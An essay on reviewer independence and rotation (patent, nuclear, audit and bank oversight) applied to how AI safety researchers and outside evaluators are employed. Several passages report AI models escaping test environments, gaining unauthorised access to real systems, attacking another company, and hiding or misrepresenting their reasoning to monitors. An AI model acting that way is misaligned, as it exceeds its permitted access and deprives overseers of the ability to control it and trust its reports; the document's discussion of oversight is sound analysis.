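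Kempf argues that banning analysts from joining firms they have recently rated would do less damage than banning them from joining any firm in the industry. Analysts would still have a reason to be accurate, since it could earn them a good job elsewhere. The patent study shows a weakness in the narrower ban, because examiners were also lenient towards firms that never hired them. An examiner who doesn't know which firm will have a vacancy next year has some reason to be lenient towards all of them. A narrow ban would probably reduce leniency towards the most likely employer but leave some towards other firms.

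Wider bans may make recruitment harder. A patent examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000 after two years, while one with a law degree can start at a law firm on as much as $160,000. Many people probably accept the lower salary because they expect the higher one later. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore warn that a cooling-off period could deter talented people from joining the patent office, and deHaan and colleagues expect that the SEC would have to raise salaries or hire weaker lawyers if it barred its lawyers from moving to private firms. Both warnings are plausible, but the studies did not measure how many recruits a ban would deter.

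Inside a single organisation, the equivalent is a ban on going back to the team under review. Chambers recommended something close to this for people who leave a finance department to run internal audit for a few years and then return. He worried that their relationship with the chief financial officer would lead them to make a colossal error, deliberately or not. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* (2013) lists his five safeguards. The audit committee should help choose and evaluate the head of audit, and should look especially hard at audits of that person's old department. The head of audit should report to someone outside that department, have terms that discourage a return to it, and stay for at least five years.

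Many companies did not meet the condition about reporting lines. In a 2013 survey of 554 internal audit managers in North America, 37% said their head of audit reported administratively to the chief financial officer, and 33% said to the chief executive. The five-year minimum gives heads of audit time to learn the job and delays their next job, but it also gives them more time to become familiar with the people they audit.

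A ban on return is a small burden in a company with dozens of finance departments, because an auditor from one can take a job in another, but it is a heavy burden in a narrow speciality. If the programme has only one valve team, the valve engineer would have to stop working on valves in order to review one, and she might reasonably refuse the loan. Before the review begins, the organisation could promise her a specific job at her present grade, under a manager who has no stake in the result. She would then have less to fear from writing a harsh report, though she might still want her old job back one day.

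### From accounts and patents to engineering

These effects will not be the same size in engineering. A junior patent examiner decides largely alone, with little supervision, while several people usually have to agree before a reactor component goes into a submarine. One lenient reviewer in a group does less harm than one deciding alone, unless everyone in the group hopes to work for the same manager.

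Builders also have more to lose from a bad review than a patent law firm does. The firm earns its fee even for a weak patent and may never hear of it again, but a company whose valve bursts may face deaths, lawsuits and lost customers. The company should therefore value a reviewer who finds the flaw. Its managers may value that reviewer less, because a delay counts against them this year and the valve may not burst until they have moved on.

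Leniency is most likely to matter where a reviewer has discretion. An auditor cannot easily misreport a bank balance, but she can accept a generous interpretation of when a sale took place. An engineer has little freedom in reading a pressure gauge and much more in deciding whether nine days of testing can replace three weeks. A test that nobody orders leaves little trace, as does an SEC case that nobody brings.

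The incentive to show skill may well be weaker in engineering than in finance. Moody's corrects its ratings in public, and defence law firms can see which SEC lawyers beat them. If an engineering reviewer insists on a stronger seal and the valve works for thirty years, nobody can be sure that the old seal would have failed. Future employers have to judge her by her reputation, much of which comes from the builders she reviewed. People who move between AI companies and the organisations that evaluate those companies may have the same difficulty showing their skill.

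A large engineering agency could find out more by copying the patent study's design. It would record every waiver request, who ruled on it, and where that person worked next. It could then check whether reviewers granted more waivers to the teams they later joined than to other teams, and whether the gap grew when those teams were hiring. The comparison would be much more convincing if the agency assigned requests at random among qualified reviewers.

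## Does a reviewer who stays with one team for years become less critical?

Reviewers who keep returning to the same place probably report fewer faults there, even if nobody there is offering them a job. But they also get to know the place, so a newcomer will miss things that her predecessor would have noticed. Limiting the length of postings gives up some of this knowledge in return for a fresh view.

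### How familiarity weakens a review

Suppose an inspector arrives at a nuclear plant and notices that a cooling pump vibrates. The plant's engineers tell her it always has and show her measurements within the permitted range. She checks the figures, agrees, and closes the matter. Three years later the vibration is slightly worse.

She is now less likely to object than a stranger. She has walked past the pump every week and now shares the engineers' assumption that the noise is normal, much as NASA's managers got used to falling foam. She likes the maintenance manager, whose children go to school with hers, and she knows that a shutdown would cause him serious trouble. If she reopens the question, she may also have to explain why she accepted the pump earlier, which is a form of self-review even though she never designed or built anything at the plant.

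Long contact can also turn a reviewer against the people she reviews. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, therefore defines an inspector's objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism. An inspector who once caught a manager hiding a leak might keep distrusting the whole plant after that manager has left.

The NRC has asked supervisors to watch for gradual changes in an inspector's behaviour. Its guidance, reproduced in GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation* (1983), lists warning signs such as passing on what the company says without checking it, or reacting to NRC policy in a way that protects the company. Supervisors were supposed to look for patterns, because one unchecked statement might only mean that the inspector was busy.

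Familiarity can also make a reviewer more critical. Some inspectors told GAO that after a couple of years at a plant, they began to see patterns in the isolated faults they had found early on, which led them to deeper problems. For instance, an inspector in her third year may know that a mislabelled valve is the sixth from the same crew, so instead of only asking someone to fix the label, as a newcomer would, she asks about the crew's training.

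### Inspectors who live near the plant

Until the late 1970s, NRC inspectors travelled to nuclear plants from regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, much of it reading records. In 1978 the agency began stationing "resident inspectors" at the plants full time. It recently had 119 of them at 57 locations, according to the NRC's *Benchmarking*. They live in the communities around the plants, so they may well meet the plant's staff outside work.

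Congress worried early on that frequent contact would make the inspectors less objective. The NRC responded with several measures, including a three-year posting limit, which it has since changed repeatedly. The NRC's *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997) covers the early history, and its *Staff Requirements* (1998) and a 2025 memorandum of the same name cover the later changes.

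| When | Maximum time at one plant | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | GAO's warning that forced moves would drive out experienced staff |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look at each plant, and experienced staff for other offices |
| 1998 | 7 years | Budget pressure |
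| 2025 | 10 years | Continued difficulty filling the posts |

The NRC has lengthened the limit mostly because of money and staffing, with little evidence of how any particular limit affects safety. In 1997 its staff wrote that experience showed the five-year policy had helped to maintain objectivity, but they offered no measurements. GAO had no more evidence when it had earlier argued the other way. It noted that the NRC had not found objectivity to be a significant problem, but acknowledged that the agency had only limited ways to test it. GAO described one case in which the NRC suspended a regional inspector, not a resident, for accepting free tickets to an entertainment event from a utility employee.

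GAO also pointed to Canada, which had kept two resident inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and had identified no cases of lost objectivity. This is only mildly reassuring, because a regulator that would notice an inspector accepting free tickets may never learn that an inspector has stopped asking about a pump.

### What a newcomer has to learn

American nuclear plants differ in design and operating procedures, so experience at one does not fully transfer to another. Resident inspectors generally told GAO that they needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a new plant. An inspector who needs 18 months would spend half of a three-year tour learning the plant, compared with 30% of a five-year tour, 21% of a seven-year tour and 15% of a ten-year tour.

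Extending a very short limit therefore preserves much more site knowledge than going from seven years to ten. The better argument for the latest extension is that it may persuade people to take the job.

These figures also hold only if inspectors stay until the limit, and many have not. In November 1997, when the limit was five years, resident inspectors had been at their current plant for an average of 1.36 years and senior residents for 2.13. The average would have been 2.5 years if everyone had served the full five and starting dates had been evenly spread. Many resident inspectors were evidently leaving or being promoted soon after they had learned the plant, or even before, and a longer limit does not keep inspectors who resign that early.

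### Moving house every few years

A posting limit usually forces a resident inspector to move house, so it is more disruptive than for an auditor who can commute to a new client. In 1983 the NRC estimated that an average inspector would lose about $7,700 on a move, because government allowances did not cover the full cost at a time of high mortgage rates. The agency had not yet forced anyone to relocate under the limit, partly because it feared that many would resign.

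There was reason to worry that inspectors would quit if ordered to move. When the residents' programme was new, the NRC filled posts by ordering experienced regional inspectors to move to the plants. In one year, 17% of its reactor operations inspectors left, up from 3.5% the year before. GAO contacted four former regional inspectors, who all said they had quit to avoid moving. GAO did not choose these four at random, but the rise in departures is hard to dismiss.

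Better allowances and extra pay did not solve the problem permanently. In the 1997 fiscal year, 39 of roughly 170 to 175 resident inspectors left the programme. Seventeen of them left the NRC altogether, only one through retirement. Recent job advertisements had drawn essentially no applicants from inside the agency, so it often hired outsiders, many of whom had at least worked at a nuclear plant.

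In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025), then an NRC commissioner, gave the same reason for supporting a ten-year limit. Hanson wrote that making inspectors move at least every seven years made it harder to fill the posts and keep people in them. A family that arrived with an eight-year-old would have to move when the child was 15 under the seven-year limit, but the ten-year limit would let the child finish school.

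Other agencies' experience suggests that the limit is only part of the problem. The Department of Energy has no limit for its representatives at nuclear sites, and most stay at one site for their whole careers. It has still struggled to fill the posts and has had to hire contractors. Its staff do not think the job helps anyone get promoted. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board dropped its limit in 2022 because it decided that keeping posts filled mattered more than any risk to objectivity. But it too has had to advertise some posts several times. Several of its residents left at the end of their tours, usually because they did not want to move back to Washington.

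### The rules since 2024

The NRC approved the ten-year limit on 16 September 2025. It also opened the job to people with a background in the physical sciences as well as engineers. Inspectors can now, as standard practice, telework full time for up to three years after a tour, so they can take another NRC job without moving right away. Recruits must still sign an agreement to move.

It is too early to know whether this has worked. Nine resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2024, according to the NRC's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2024* (2025). The following year's summary (2026) reported seven such offices in 2025. But the new limit was in force for less than four months of 2025, so it probably explains little of the improvement.

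In 2024 the NRC also weakened the limit, though less obviously, by allowing managers to give an inspector several tours at the same plant, even without a posting elsewhere in between. It kept the seven-year cap on each tour. Read literally, the two rules would have let an inspector finish seven years at a plant and start again the next day.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) examined these rules after a complaint about one inspector's assignments. The inspector had served a tour at one plant, worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving its operator, and then become resident inspector at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. The office concluded that NRC managers had followed the policy but that the agency's guidance was inconsistent, which could make people doubt its oversight. Because the same company ran both plants, the move would have done little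 to weaken any ties between the inspector and the company's managers.

The NRC is stricter about the inspectors who live near certain nuclear fuel plants. Its manual for them, *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), also sets a ten-year limit, but says that inspectors should not normally return to the same plant even after working elsewhere. A promotion at the plant does not restart the ten years. Inspectors must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. A new inspector typically overlaps with the old one for about three months, so the departing inspector can explain what she has been watching and why.

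### Do returning reviewers find less?

The NRC could use its own records to check whether inspectors report fewer or less serious problems as their tours go on, and whether the number of reported problems jumps when a new inspector arrives. For now, the best data come from factories, banks and company accounts.

Clothing brands and other companies pay private auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories obey rules on matters such as working hours and fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had audited the factory before. According to *What Brands Can Do to Monitor Factory Conditions in a Global Supply Chain* (2016), a Harvard Business School article about the research, the study compared different teams' findings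 at the same factory, and teams whose members were all new to the factory tended to find the most violations.

Factories may fix some problems after their first audit, leaving fewer to find later, so it matters that the researchers compared returning auditors with new ones and not just first visits with second visits. Even so, a longer list of violations is not always more accurate. A newcomer might report a locked door as a blocked fire exit, while a returning auditor knows that it leads to a cupboard.

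The same study found that less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer violations. Auditors therefore seem to report more violations when they have more auditing experience but less experience of the particular factory. This favours sending a veteran auditor to a factory she has never seen. But factory audits are brief, and auditors check things that are much the same everywhere, such as fire exits, so an auditor who changes factories loses far less useful knowledge than an inspector who leaves a reactor after two years of learning it.

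Auditing company accounts is a closer match, because auditors need months to understand a large business. In the United States, the partner in charge of a listed company's audit must hand it over after five years, though the audit firm can stay. Research on such rules has produced conflicting results. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses Chinese records of the corrections that auditors made to companies' draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a new partner's first year after a forced change, as one would expect if a new reviewer notices more errors. They were also more frequent in the departing partner's last year, perhaps because partners corrected errors they had previously accepted before a colleague could see them.

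Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) studied American audit partners in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*. They found no evidence that audit quality declined over a partner's five-year term, and little sign that it improved when a new partner took over. New partners' audits took more hours.

The result may differ from the factory study's because an audit partner works with a large team, and other people check the work. Researchers also cannot use the American data to find out whether partners become careless in, say, their tenth year, because the five-year rule stops anyone from staying that long. The result is therefore reassuring about postings of up to five years but provides almost no evidence about the NRC's new limit.

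The behavior of the departing Chinese partners suggests that a posting limit may have some of its effect before anyone moves. The inspector with the vibrating pump might reopen the question herself if she knew a stranger would read her files next spring.

### Two regulators at the same bank

State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many American banks, and they rate the bank's health at the end of each visit. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this arrangement to compare the two groups of examiners. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010. Examinations took place every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size and condition. Neither regulator could choose the healthier banks or the better years, because a fixed timetable determined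 whose turn it was.

Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners at the same bank. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse loans and lower profits under federal examiners, who may have made them admit to losses sooner. The leniency seems to have been harmful, because banks failed more often in states with more lenient examiners.

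The study does not show that state examiners had grown too close to their local banks. It did not measure how long any examiner had known a bank, and the federal examiners also kept coming back. A 2012 version of the paper said that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states, but the published version found no support for explanations based on the regulators' self-interest, including the revolving door. It attributed the gap to the weight that regulators gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to differences in their resources.

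A state examiner who has never met a bank's managers might still rate the bank more leniently if the town's paper mill has just closed, because a harsh rating could make the bank cut its lending there. If a resident inspector at a nuclear plant is lenient for a similar reason, replacing him with another from the same office will not help, because the new inspector will have the same priorities.

### Keeping the knowledge while adding fresh eyes

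Moving the reviewer breaks up friendships and puts old approvals in front of someone who did not make them. It also loses more site knowledge than any other remedy. A handover and good files can save some of that knowledge, but an inspector may not write down that one shift supervisor gets vague when something is wrong.

Adding a second reviewer brings in a newcomer's view while keeping the first reviewer's knowledge. The NRC intends to keep at least two resident inspectors at every reactor site, according to its *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025). If two inspectors each serve ten years and start five years apart, one will always have been there for at least five years and the other for no more than five. The newer inspector can ask why everybody ignores a particular pump, and the longer-serving one can explain its history.

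But two people who work in the same office for years may come to hold the same assumptions. In the Halden experiment, the advisor helped crews avoid groupthink only when sitting in another room. A visitor from a different plant is more independent than a permanent colleague. GAO found that most of the 21 residents it interviewed liked the idea of occasionally spending about two weeks at other plants. One pointed out that inspectors have to judge whether a plant is clean, and asked "how 'clean' is 'clean'?" An inspector who has seen only one plant for eight years has no other plant to compare it with when making that judgment.

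These exchanges cost little and don't require anyone to move, but they are easy to drop when an agency is short of people. In 2025 the NRC gave itself a red rating, the worst, on its measure of whether residents were getting varied experience to protect their objectivity. It blamed a government shutdown and expected to recover in 2026. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* describes a leaner inspection framework that the agency adopted in March 2026. Together with changes made in 2025 and others proposed for security inspections, the framework cuts routine inspection hours for reactors by 38%. The agency has said residents may spend some of the time they save inspecting other plants. More plants would then get an inspector from outside, though residents would spend less time inspecting their own.

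Having two organisations take turns, as bank regulators do, can also preserve site knowledge, because each can keep sending people who know the bank. It is the only one of these remedies that addresses an outlook shared by a whole office, and comparing the two sets of ratings reveals leniency. However, both organisations have to learn the site, and the more lenient one can undo the other's work. Taking turns would also be awkward at a reactor, where an inspector has to be present all year. A second organisation could instead carry out an occasional major inspection, as the nuclear industry's own evaluators already do.

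GAO also suggested changing the resident inspector's supervisor every three years, which would preserve the inspector's knowledge of the site. The new supervisor would not know the plant as well, but could notice if the inspector had stopped checking what the company told her.

For a complicated site, the best arrangement is probably a long posting with regular visits from outside reviewers. A ten-year limit can serve as a backstop. The visitors should choose which of the resident reviewer's old approvals to reopen, since she is unlikely to suggest the ones she got wrong.

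## How are AI safety researchers and evaluators employed today?

AI companies employ safety researchers both to build safeguards and to test them. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let evaluators from other organisations work on their premises. Job titles don't reliably show who does what, because an "alignment researcher" may be a builder, a reviewer or both.

### Which jobs build and which review?

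Alignment research aims to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. On a small team, the researcher who invents a training method to make a model lie less often may also design the tests meant to elicit lies. She would then be evaluating a method she hopes will work.

Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal activity produces its answers. Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities on 3 December 2026. According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team will concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be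 a primary line of defence.

The change brings some interpretability researchers closer to building, because a monitor is a safeguard that someone else has to test. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of working with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, to stress-test a monitor.

Engineers who train a product to refuse dangerous requests are builders, while people who test for dangerous capabilities are reviewers. Reviewers might measure whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company asked outside experts to work through their own biological scenarios with a version of the model that refuses nothing. The experts then scored how much help it gave.

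This testing can be hazardous. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Fortune, 2026). Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. Testers now have to build ways to contain a system as well as judge it.

Internal risk reviewers collect the test results and judge whether the company can safely continue training a model, use it internally or release it. Governments have reviewers too, at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department.

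| Job | Usual role | What can blur it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Both | Researchers test their own methods |
| Interpretability research | Both | A tool for inspecting models can become a safeguard |
| Safety training in product teams | Builder | The job title may say "safety" |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Reviewer | Testers also build the test environments |
| Internal risk review | Reviewer | The people in charge may also run model development |
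| Outside evaluation | Reviewer | Some evaluators help the company fix its models |
| Government institutes | Reviewer | Some staff used to build models |

### Who decides whether to release a model?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles severe risks. Under the April 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group of company staff reviews the evidence about a model and recommends what to do. The company's leaders decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

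In 2024, Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". That October, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also became its responsible scaling officer. He understood the models extremely well, but he now held both a development job and a review job. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said in April 2025 that a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, reviewed its research and projects. It also said that a separate council on the risks of very advanced AI, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommended safety measures.

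In all three companies, specialists mostly advised and executives decided, as in the space shuttle program before the Columbia accident. None of these advisers had a power as strong as NASA's current technical authority, which lets a delegated engineer refuse a waiver. An OpenAI adviser who is overruled can still use the company's internal reporting system. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* covers AI safety concerns as well as misconduct, forbids retaliation and has a section on reporting outside the company.

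These frameworks set out who makes decisions about models, but not what job a reviewer should have held before or will hold next. A formal rotation scheme would more likely appear in a company's internal personnel rules. Individual moves are easier to see. Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's preparedness team, moved from judging models to improving them when he took a job on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor later ran recruiting. OpenAI advertised the post again in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. These look like ordinary reassignments, but their effect resembles that of short tours of duty because each new head had to learn the job from the beginning.

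### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team began with high status. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led it, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

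Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic the same month. An alignment researcher without computing power is in much the same position as NASA's safety engineers who had no laboratory. The US lawmakers Warren and Trahan wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing the company's 2022 commitment to invest in safety and policy research even at some commercial cost.

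Later in 2024 OpenAI created a mission alignment team to ensure that very advanced AI benefits everyone. The company dismantled this team too in February 2026, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), which credited the news to the journalist Casey Newton. By early October OpenAI had also fired some safety researchers. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concluded that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

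Dissolving a safety team does not necessarily reduce the amount of safety work. Moving safety researchers into product groups is a form of embedded safety, and some of them may have more influence there than in a separate department. But OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year and its mission alignment team less than two years. A researcher choosing between a safety team and a development team at OpenAI might reasonably worry that the safety team would be dissolved before she came up for promotion.

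### Pay and shares

Safety work at AI companies pays fairly well. In 2025, OpenAI advertised a head of preparedness post at $555,000 a year plus shares. Non-profits try to keep up; in *Careers*, for example, METR offers base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies.

Base salary doesn't include shares, which can be worth far more. Anthropic is now a listed company, so its employees can see what their shares are worth every day. Suppose an internal reviewer owns $2 million of shares, and her report delays a new model. If the share price falls by 5%, she loses $100,000. Finding a serious fault might save the company from a much greater loss, but that benefit is uncertain and may take years to appear, while the fall in price is immediate.

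If a company forbade its reviewers to own shares but let its builders keep theirs, reviewing would become one of its worst-paid technical jobs, and researchers who care about both safety and money would have a strong reason to stay in development. Safety researchers disagree about how to resolve this conflict between independence and status. Some think that anyone who influences a risk assessment should sell their shares, while others worry more about losing able people.

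Evaluators can also find it difficult to sell shares in a former employer. Barnes, who founded METR and used to work at OpenAI, made a legally binding pledge in September 2021 to donate 80% of any OpenAI shares. OpenAI would not let her donate the shares directly, and she could sell them only occasionally. An evaluator in this position has a financial interest in her former employer even if she is trying to give up her shares.

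### Do safety staff have influence?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the company's recruits came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost without fail, he says, those companies then become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a good reputation for safety also helps a company hire for development roles, which gives it a reason to treat safety work well. He is describing his own company's success, though, and gives no figures.

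Senior staff also worry about safety. In September 2026 Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. That month Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. In a report on an Anthropic researcher's resignation, Fortune (2026) quoted Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks thought that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

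The most detailed evidence is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. According to the report, many employees at the two companies no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely. The models have been hard to contain or control in tests, and researchers told Mills that some models hide their reasoning or give a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees who understood the risks feared executives would choose profit over safety.

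OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow time to improve security. If the delay happened as Anthropic described, it is better evidence of the influence of safety and security staff than any job title.

Two dozen people are a small share of the two companies' employees, and those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, the report describes a lively argument inside the companies about whether to release or even train models. This seems closer to NASA during the Starliner flight than during Columbia's last mission, when safety staff were largely silent. But the fear about executives suggests that many employees don't think they can stop a release, even if their objections are heard.

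### Outside evaluators on company premises

An embedded evaluator is a reviewer who works inside an AI company with some of an employee's access but has a separate employer. The name is confusing because the arrangement is almost the opposite of embedded safety. Embedded evaluators are more like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants.

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the British evaluation group Apollo Research, argued that such tests could not have caught that summer's attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. An evaluator inside the company can examine earlier versions of the model, see how it behaves when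 employees use it, and ask the engineers what went wrong.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and the following month six METR employees began working in its offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

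Altman promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" as well. The programme that OpenAI announced in November gives four organisations narrower tasks:

- Apollo Research has a team of six there for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.
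- Transluce, a non-profit, has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce stated in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can ask it to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI has kept internal, which are the ones that most worry OpenAI's employees. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will still get the full report.

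Access to people is limited too. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's team must tell OpenAI before having a substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

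These restrictions matter because an embedded evaluator's main advantage is access to informal knowledge that isn't in the files. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that her team had skipped a test to meet a deadline, an Apollo evaluator could not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or he established it another way. He could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited his conclusions. The pilots are also short. Transluce's team will leave OpenAI after six weeks, while resident inspectors generally needed a year or two to feel comfortable at a new nuclear plant.

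### Are the outside evaluators independent?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement for evaluators and says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. The evaluators' own policies go further in some respects. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Apollo Research discusses its own conflict-of-interest policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the rules for its new programme.

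METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks the same standard might often disqualify METR's staff.

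METR's published work is some evidence against such capture. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. A captured reviewer would probably have been more lenient. One critical review doesn't rule out leniency elsewhere, but it shows that METR will publicly disagree with a company that gives it valuable access.

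The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. METR, itself an evaluator, contributed to it, so evaluators have partly written their own rules. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. If so, an evaluator could consider a job offer from a company while judging its model. Federal rules on seeking employment would normally require a CAISI employee in that position to withdraw from the evaluation.

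Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access to influence an evaluation. An individual evaluator who hopes for a job at the company faces a similar pressure, but here it affects the whole organisation. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but it expects to assess OpenAI more thoroughly in early 2027. The two have not settled the details, so Transluce has a reason not to annoy OpenAI before then. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI refused, which partly addresses the problem by making refusals public.

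Goodfire's position is more awkward, because an evaluator that helps to debug a model is also partly building it. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but Mowshowitz thinks its work at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work.

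Companies and evaluators also write papers together. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists joint work with OpenAI on training meant to prevent scheming, on models' awareness of being tested, and on models that learn to please whoever grades them. Such projects help outsiders learn how a company trains its models. They also create ties, and Apollo may now have to judge models whose training drew on research it helped produce, which would be a mild form of self-review.

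### Movement between companies, evaluators and governments

The field is small, and many of its senior people have moved between AI companies, nonprofits and government. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Paul Christiano ran an alignment team at OpenAI, founded the research centre where METR began, and in 2024 became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed CAISI. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025.

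Policy staff also change jobs. OpenAI hired Dean Ball, an architect of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*.

These moves bring expertise to organisations that would struggle to develop it themselves. Few people have trained the most advanced models, and nearly all of them learned how at a handful of companies. A government institute that refused to hire from those companies would have trouble finding anyone who knew which shortcuts to look for. But an evaluator in a field with so few employers can guess where her next job might be, and patent examiners were lenient even towards firms that were only potential employers. Nobody seems to have studied whether AI evaluators behave similarly.

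A company can also influence former staff directly. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI released former employees from the promise soon afterwards. If it had not, an employee who left to join an evaluator might have risked losing a large sum by publishing a harsh report.

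### The European code and internal audit

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its chapter on safety and security covers who inside a company should be responsible for severe risks.

In the code's model arrangement, the executives who run research and product development are responsible for the risks they create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work and must not run either function. A chief science officer would be an awkward choice for this monitoring role. A board committee or another independent body oversees the process, and someone such as a head of internal audit checks that it works. Companies should also give staff who assess risks enough independence to reach an unbiased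 view.

The code calls for outside evaluators in addition to a company's own tests, with exceptions, for instance if the company has looked early enough and cannot find anyone qualified. That exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company that wanted to avoid outsiders might not look very hard.

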